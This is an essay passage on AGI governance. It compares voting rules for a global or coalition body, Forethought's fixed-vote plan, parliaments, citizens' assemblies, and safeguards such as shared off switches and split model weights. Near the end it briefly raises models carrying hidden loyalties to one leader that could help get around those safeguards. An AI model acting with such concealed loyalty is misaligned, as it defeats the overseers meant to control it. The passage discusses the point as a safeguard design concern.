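The boldest reply is that AGI would concentrate power even more if nobody controlled its development. Forethought argued that a company would by default make its AGI obey either the chief executive or the company's governance system. If it obeyed the chief executive, that one person might come to rule. If it obeyed the governance system, power would formally belong to the largest shareholders, a small fraction of society, and the chief executive might still outwit or ignore the board. Like the argument that a joint project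 could become a world government, this one holds only if AGI leads quickly to a decisive advantage.

That is a good reason to supervise a lone company, but a weaker one for replacing several supervised companies with a government project. MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledged in a footnote that government-led development might concentrate power more, because governments face fewer checks than companies. A reader of their note added that democracies have never had to restrain leaders who could gain so much power so quickly.

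### What "democratic" could mean for the whole world

Supporters of a democratic global body would have to agree on how to count votes. The rules international organisations use today give countries very different shares of the vote.

| Voting rule | United States | China | India | Tuvalu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One state, one vote (General Assembly) | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| One person, one vote | 4.2% | 17.2% | 17.8% | 0.0001% |
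| Votes weighted mainly by economic size (International Monetary Fund) | 16.5% | 6.1% | 2.6% | 0.03% |
| Council with vetoes (Security Council) | One vote of 15, and a veto | One vote of 15, and a veto | One vote, when elected | One vote, when elected |

Each state has one vote in the General Assembly, whatever its population. Tuvalu has about 9,500 people and India about 1.46 billion, so a citizen of Tuvalu has roughly 154,000 times the voting weight of a citizen of India.

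The Assembly decides important questions by two-thirds of the members voting, which means 129 if all 193 take part. *Binding UNGA Decisions Without Charter Amendment* (2017), published by the world federalist group WFM-Canada, puts the 129 least populous members' share of the world's people at not much more than 8 per cent. The UN's population estimates for 2025 put it at just under 9 per cent, or about 720 million of 8.23 billion people. If those members voted together, they could pass a resolution against the wishes of governments representing more than 90 per cent of humanity. The 65 least populous members, with about 1 per cent of the world's people, could block one.

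This matters little now because most Assembly resolutions are only recommendations. If the Assembly could order a country to close its data centres, it would matter a great deal, and no large country would accept that.

If votes were allocated by population, China and India would together hold 35 per cent, and the United States would hold about a quarter of its present share at the International Monetary Fund (IMF). The IMF's voting rule favours rich countries. The fund's most important decisions need 85 per cent of the votes, and the United States holds more than 15 per cent, so it can block them alone.

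A double majority would avoid some of these problems. Most European Union laws need the support of 55 per cent of member governments, representing 65 per cent of the population. Under a similar global rule, neither the 129 smallest countries nor China and India could win alone. But more groups could block a decision, and the effect would depend on what happened when a vote failed. Deadlock would keep development paused if AI companies needed the body's permission to train a larger model, but it would end a ban that the body had to renew every year.

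### How many people would have a say?

Allocating votes by population is democratic only if people can choose who votes on their behalf. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) classified 92 countries as autocracies and 87 as democracies at the end of 2025. The report comes from V-Dem, a research institute at the University of Gothenburg that asks thousands of experts to rate political systems.

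| Type of government | Share of the world's people |
|---|---|
| Liberal democracy, with fair elections and strong courts and legislatures | 7% |
| Electoral democracy, with fair elections but weaker checks | 19% |
| Electoral autocracy, with elections that are not free and fair enough | 46% |
| Closed autocracy | 28% |

If governments cast the votes, autocracies would hold about 51 per cent of them under one state, one vote, and 74 per cent if votes were weighted by population. Weighting by population would treat people more equally, but it would also give more power to governments that do not answer to their people.

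The 74 per cent figure depends heavily on India, which V-Dem counts as an electoral autocracy. Without India's 18 per cent of the world's people, it would be about 56 per cent. According to Our World in Data, the number of people with democratic rights fell from 3.9 billion in 2016 to 2.2 billion in 2025, and India accounts for most of the fall. But India's governing party lost its parliamentary majority in the 2024 election, so not all of the 74 per cent lack influence over their rulers.

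The trend also affects the two countries that matter most to AI. China is a closed autocracy. Nord and colleagues no longer classify the United States as a liberal democracy, a status it had held for over 50 years. They found that Congress's power to restrain the president fell by a third in 2025, to its lowest level in more than a century, although elections remained largely unaffected. MIRI's two-member council would therefore split power equally between a closed autocracy and a country whose checks on power are weakening.

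### Forethought's plan for fixed votes

Forethought proposed that a coalition of democracies govern the first AGI project, which would avoid the problem of autocracies. It rejected global democracy partly because of American reluctance, and gave two other reasons. First, the coalition would already represent hundreds of millions of people, so including everyone would multiply that number by only about ten, whereas going from a single ruler to 100 million people multiplies it by 100 million. Second, a global electorate might favour authoritarian rule.

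People want a vote partly to protect themselves, though the argument about numbers supports representation mainly as a way to include many moral views. A coalition that included many opinions could still treat outsiders badly, and the outsiders would have no way to remove it.

To support its worry about authoritarian voters, Forethought reported that 64 per cent of people in a survey of 24 countries thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern their country. It reported a figure of 31 per cent for the eight countries most likely to join the project. The original study, Pew Research Center's *Who likes authoritarianism, and how do they want to change their government?* (2024), gives a median of 31 per cent across all 24 countries. National figures range from 8 per cent in Sweden to 85 per cent in India, with Indonesia at 77 per cent.

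Forethought's 64 per cent and Pew's 31 per cent for all 24 countries can both be right. Pew's figure is a median, which gives Sweden and India equal weight, while Forethought's is probably an average weighted by population. India has more than 40 per cent of the people in the 24 countries, so it alone would contribute about 35 of the 64 percentage points. Forethought's separate figure of 31 per cent for likely members is also plausible, since The Independent reports 32 per cent for the United States and 37 per cent for Britain from the same survey.

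The survey shows more support for unchecked rule in poorer countries, but it is weak evidence that their people would vote to end democracy, because respondents could approve of several systems at once. Pew Research Center's *Representative Democracy Remains a Popular Ideal* reports majorities for representative democracy in every country, with a median of 77 per cent. When Pew asked an open-ended question about how to improve democracy, no more than 1 per cent of people in any country suggested replacing it with something undemocratic.

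Forethought wanted each country in the coalition to have a fixed share of the votes, with some shares larger than others. If every country had an equal vote, about 100 smaller countries would each have at least 100 times as much power per person as the United States. Votes based on population could reward whichever country's population grew fastest, and Forethought thought AGI might allow very rapid growth, for example if countries created digital citizens. It conceded that fixed shares could eventually become badly out of proportion to population. If a country with 10 per cent of the votes grew from 10 to 50 per cent of the population, each of its citizens would have a fifth of the average voting weight.

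In the more detailed plan modelled on Intelsat, the United States could pass ordinary decisions alone with its 52 per cent of the votes. According to Forethought, major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founding members, so the United States could also block any of them. The nine founders have about 9 per cent of the world's people, almost the same share as the 129 smallest UN members, which together form the least representative two-thirds majority possible in the General Assembly. The plan would therefore be no more representative of humanity than that majority, though voters in its member countries could remove their own governments.

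Forethought wanted these arrangements to expire after a set number of years, as Intelsat's did, because people would know more by then and could ask AGI for advice. An expiry date is sensible given the uncertainty, but it would restrain the project only if the project lost its power on that date. If the old rules continued until everyone agreed on new ones, a country with 52 per cent of the votes would have little reason to agree.

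### Parliaments and lotteries

Ordinary people could also take part without going through their governments. Surveys have found majorities for a democratic world government in most countries, but nobody has elected a world parliament. The nearest proposal is a UN parliamentary assembly. A campaign has promoted it since 2007, and the European Parliament has endorsed it. The General Assembly could create it as an advisory body under Article 22 of the Charter, which would require no amendment and so avoid the risk of a veto. National parliaments would send members at first, and countries could hold direct elections later.

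Seats could be shared out in proportion to the square root of each country's population. India would then have far more seats than Tuvalu, but representation would still be very unequal: a citizen of Tuvalu would have about 390 times the weight of a citizen of India, compared with 154,000 times if every country had the same number of seats. Autocracies' seats would be a problem under any formula, because a ruling party that controls its country's parliament would choose the delegates.

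The European Parliament shows that such a body can gain power over time. It began in 1952 as an assembly of 78 national legislators with little power. Voters first elected it directly in 1979, and it gained an equal say over some laws in 1993. The Pan-African Parliament has developed more slowly. It opened in 2004 as an advisory body, and a 2014 agreement to give it limited lawmaking powers had not taken effect a decade later. Neither precedent suggests that a UN assembly could restrain an AI authority within a few years.

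Citizens' assemblies can start much sooner. Organisers choose members by lottery, and the members hear from experts, discuss the question and make recommendations. Ireland's parliament agreed in advance to consider the report of an assembly of 99 citizens. In 2017 the assembly recommended that the country allow abortion, and voters approved the change in a referendum the following year.

The Global Assembly of 2021 tried the method on climate change. Its organisers used a lottery weighted by population to choose 100 locations, recruited candidates nearby, and then drew members to match the world's mix of age, sex, education and views on climate change. The 100 members came from 49 countries, met online with interpreters and presented a declaration at that year's climate conference. An evaluation led by Nicole Curato of the University of Canberra found that members from very different backgrounds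 could deliberate together but had little effect on the negotiations. A sample of 100 is also so small that, even with a perfect lottery, a question that splits the world evenly could easily get 40 or 60 per cent support in the assembly.

In 2023, Meta and researchers at Stanford University asked 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to discuss how chatbots should behave. They did not ask the participants how fast companies should develop AI. Meta chose the subject and did not have to follow the results.

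An assembly chosen by lottery could decide when to end a halt, but it would be unsuited to inspecting data centres or responding to a violation within hours. Its vote could supply the test of public support that the 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* lacks. For instance, a treaty could require two-thirds of a global assembly of 1,000 people to agree before a halt ends. The treaty would have to protect members from pressure at home, which would be hardest in autocracies, where most of the world's people live.

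### If the body itself controls advanced AI

Constitutions restrain rulers partly because rulers need other people. Soldiers can refuse to fire, officials can refuse illegal orders, and taxpayers can withhold money. A body whose AI could fight, administer and produce wealth in their place would no longer need their cooperation. Courts, elections and expiry dates on its mandate would then limit the body only as long as it chose to respect them.

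| Safeguard | Against an agency that only enforces a limit | Against a project that has AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Courts and votes | Strong, because the agency depends on states to act for it | Weak once AI can replace officials and soldiers |
| Control of its budget | Strong | Weak once the project earns its own income |
| A member's right to leave | Strong, though leaving could end the limit | Weak, because the AGI stays behind |
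| Expiry date | Strong | Weak unless outsiders can switch off the computers |
| Shared off switches | Not needed | Useful while they reach every copy |
| A rival with comparable AI | Not needed | Strong, but the project exists to prevent one |

The safeguards most likely to survive give several governments physical control before the AI becomes powerful. In Forethought's plan, the leaders of all the founding members would have access to switches that shut down the project's data centres. The project would also encrypt its models' weights and give each founder only a part, so that no government could take a complete model from storage.

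Even these would not be reliable. A model has to be usable somewhere to run, and half the data centres would be in the United States, where the government could seize them. The switches could not stop a stolen copy running elsewhere. If any one founder could shut everything down, a single hostile or hacked government could stop the project, but if several had to act together, they might hesitate until it was too late. The founders would also need independent inspectors to test each model for hidden loyalties before anyone relied on it, because a model secretly loyal to one leader could help that leader get around the other safeguards.

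A treaty agency that prevented everyone from building AGI would be much easier to restrain. Members could stop funding it, refuse its requests or leave. But a member that wanted to resume building AGI could use the same powers.
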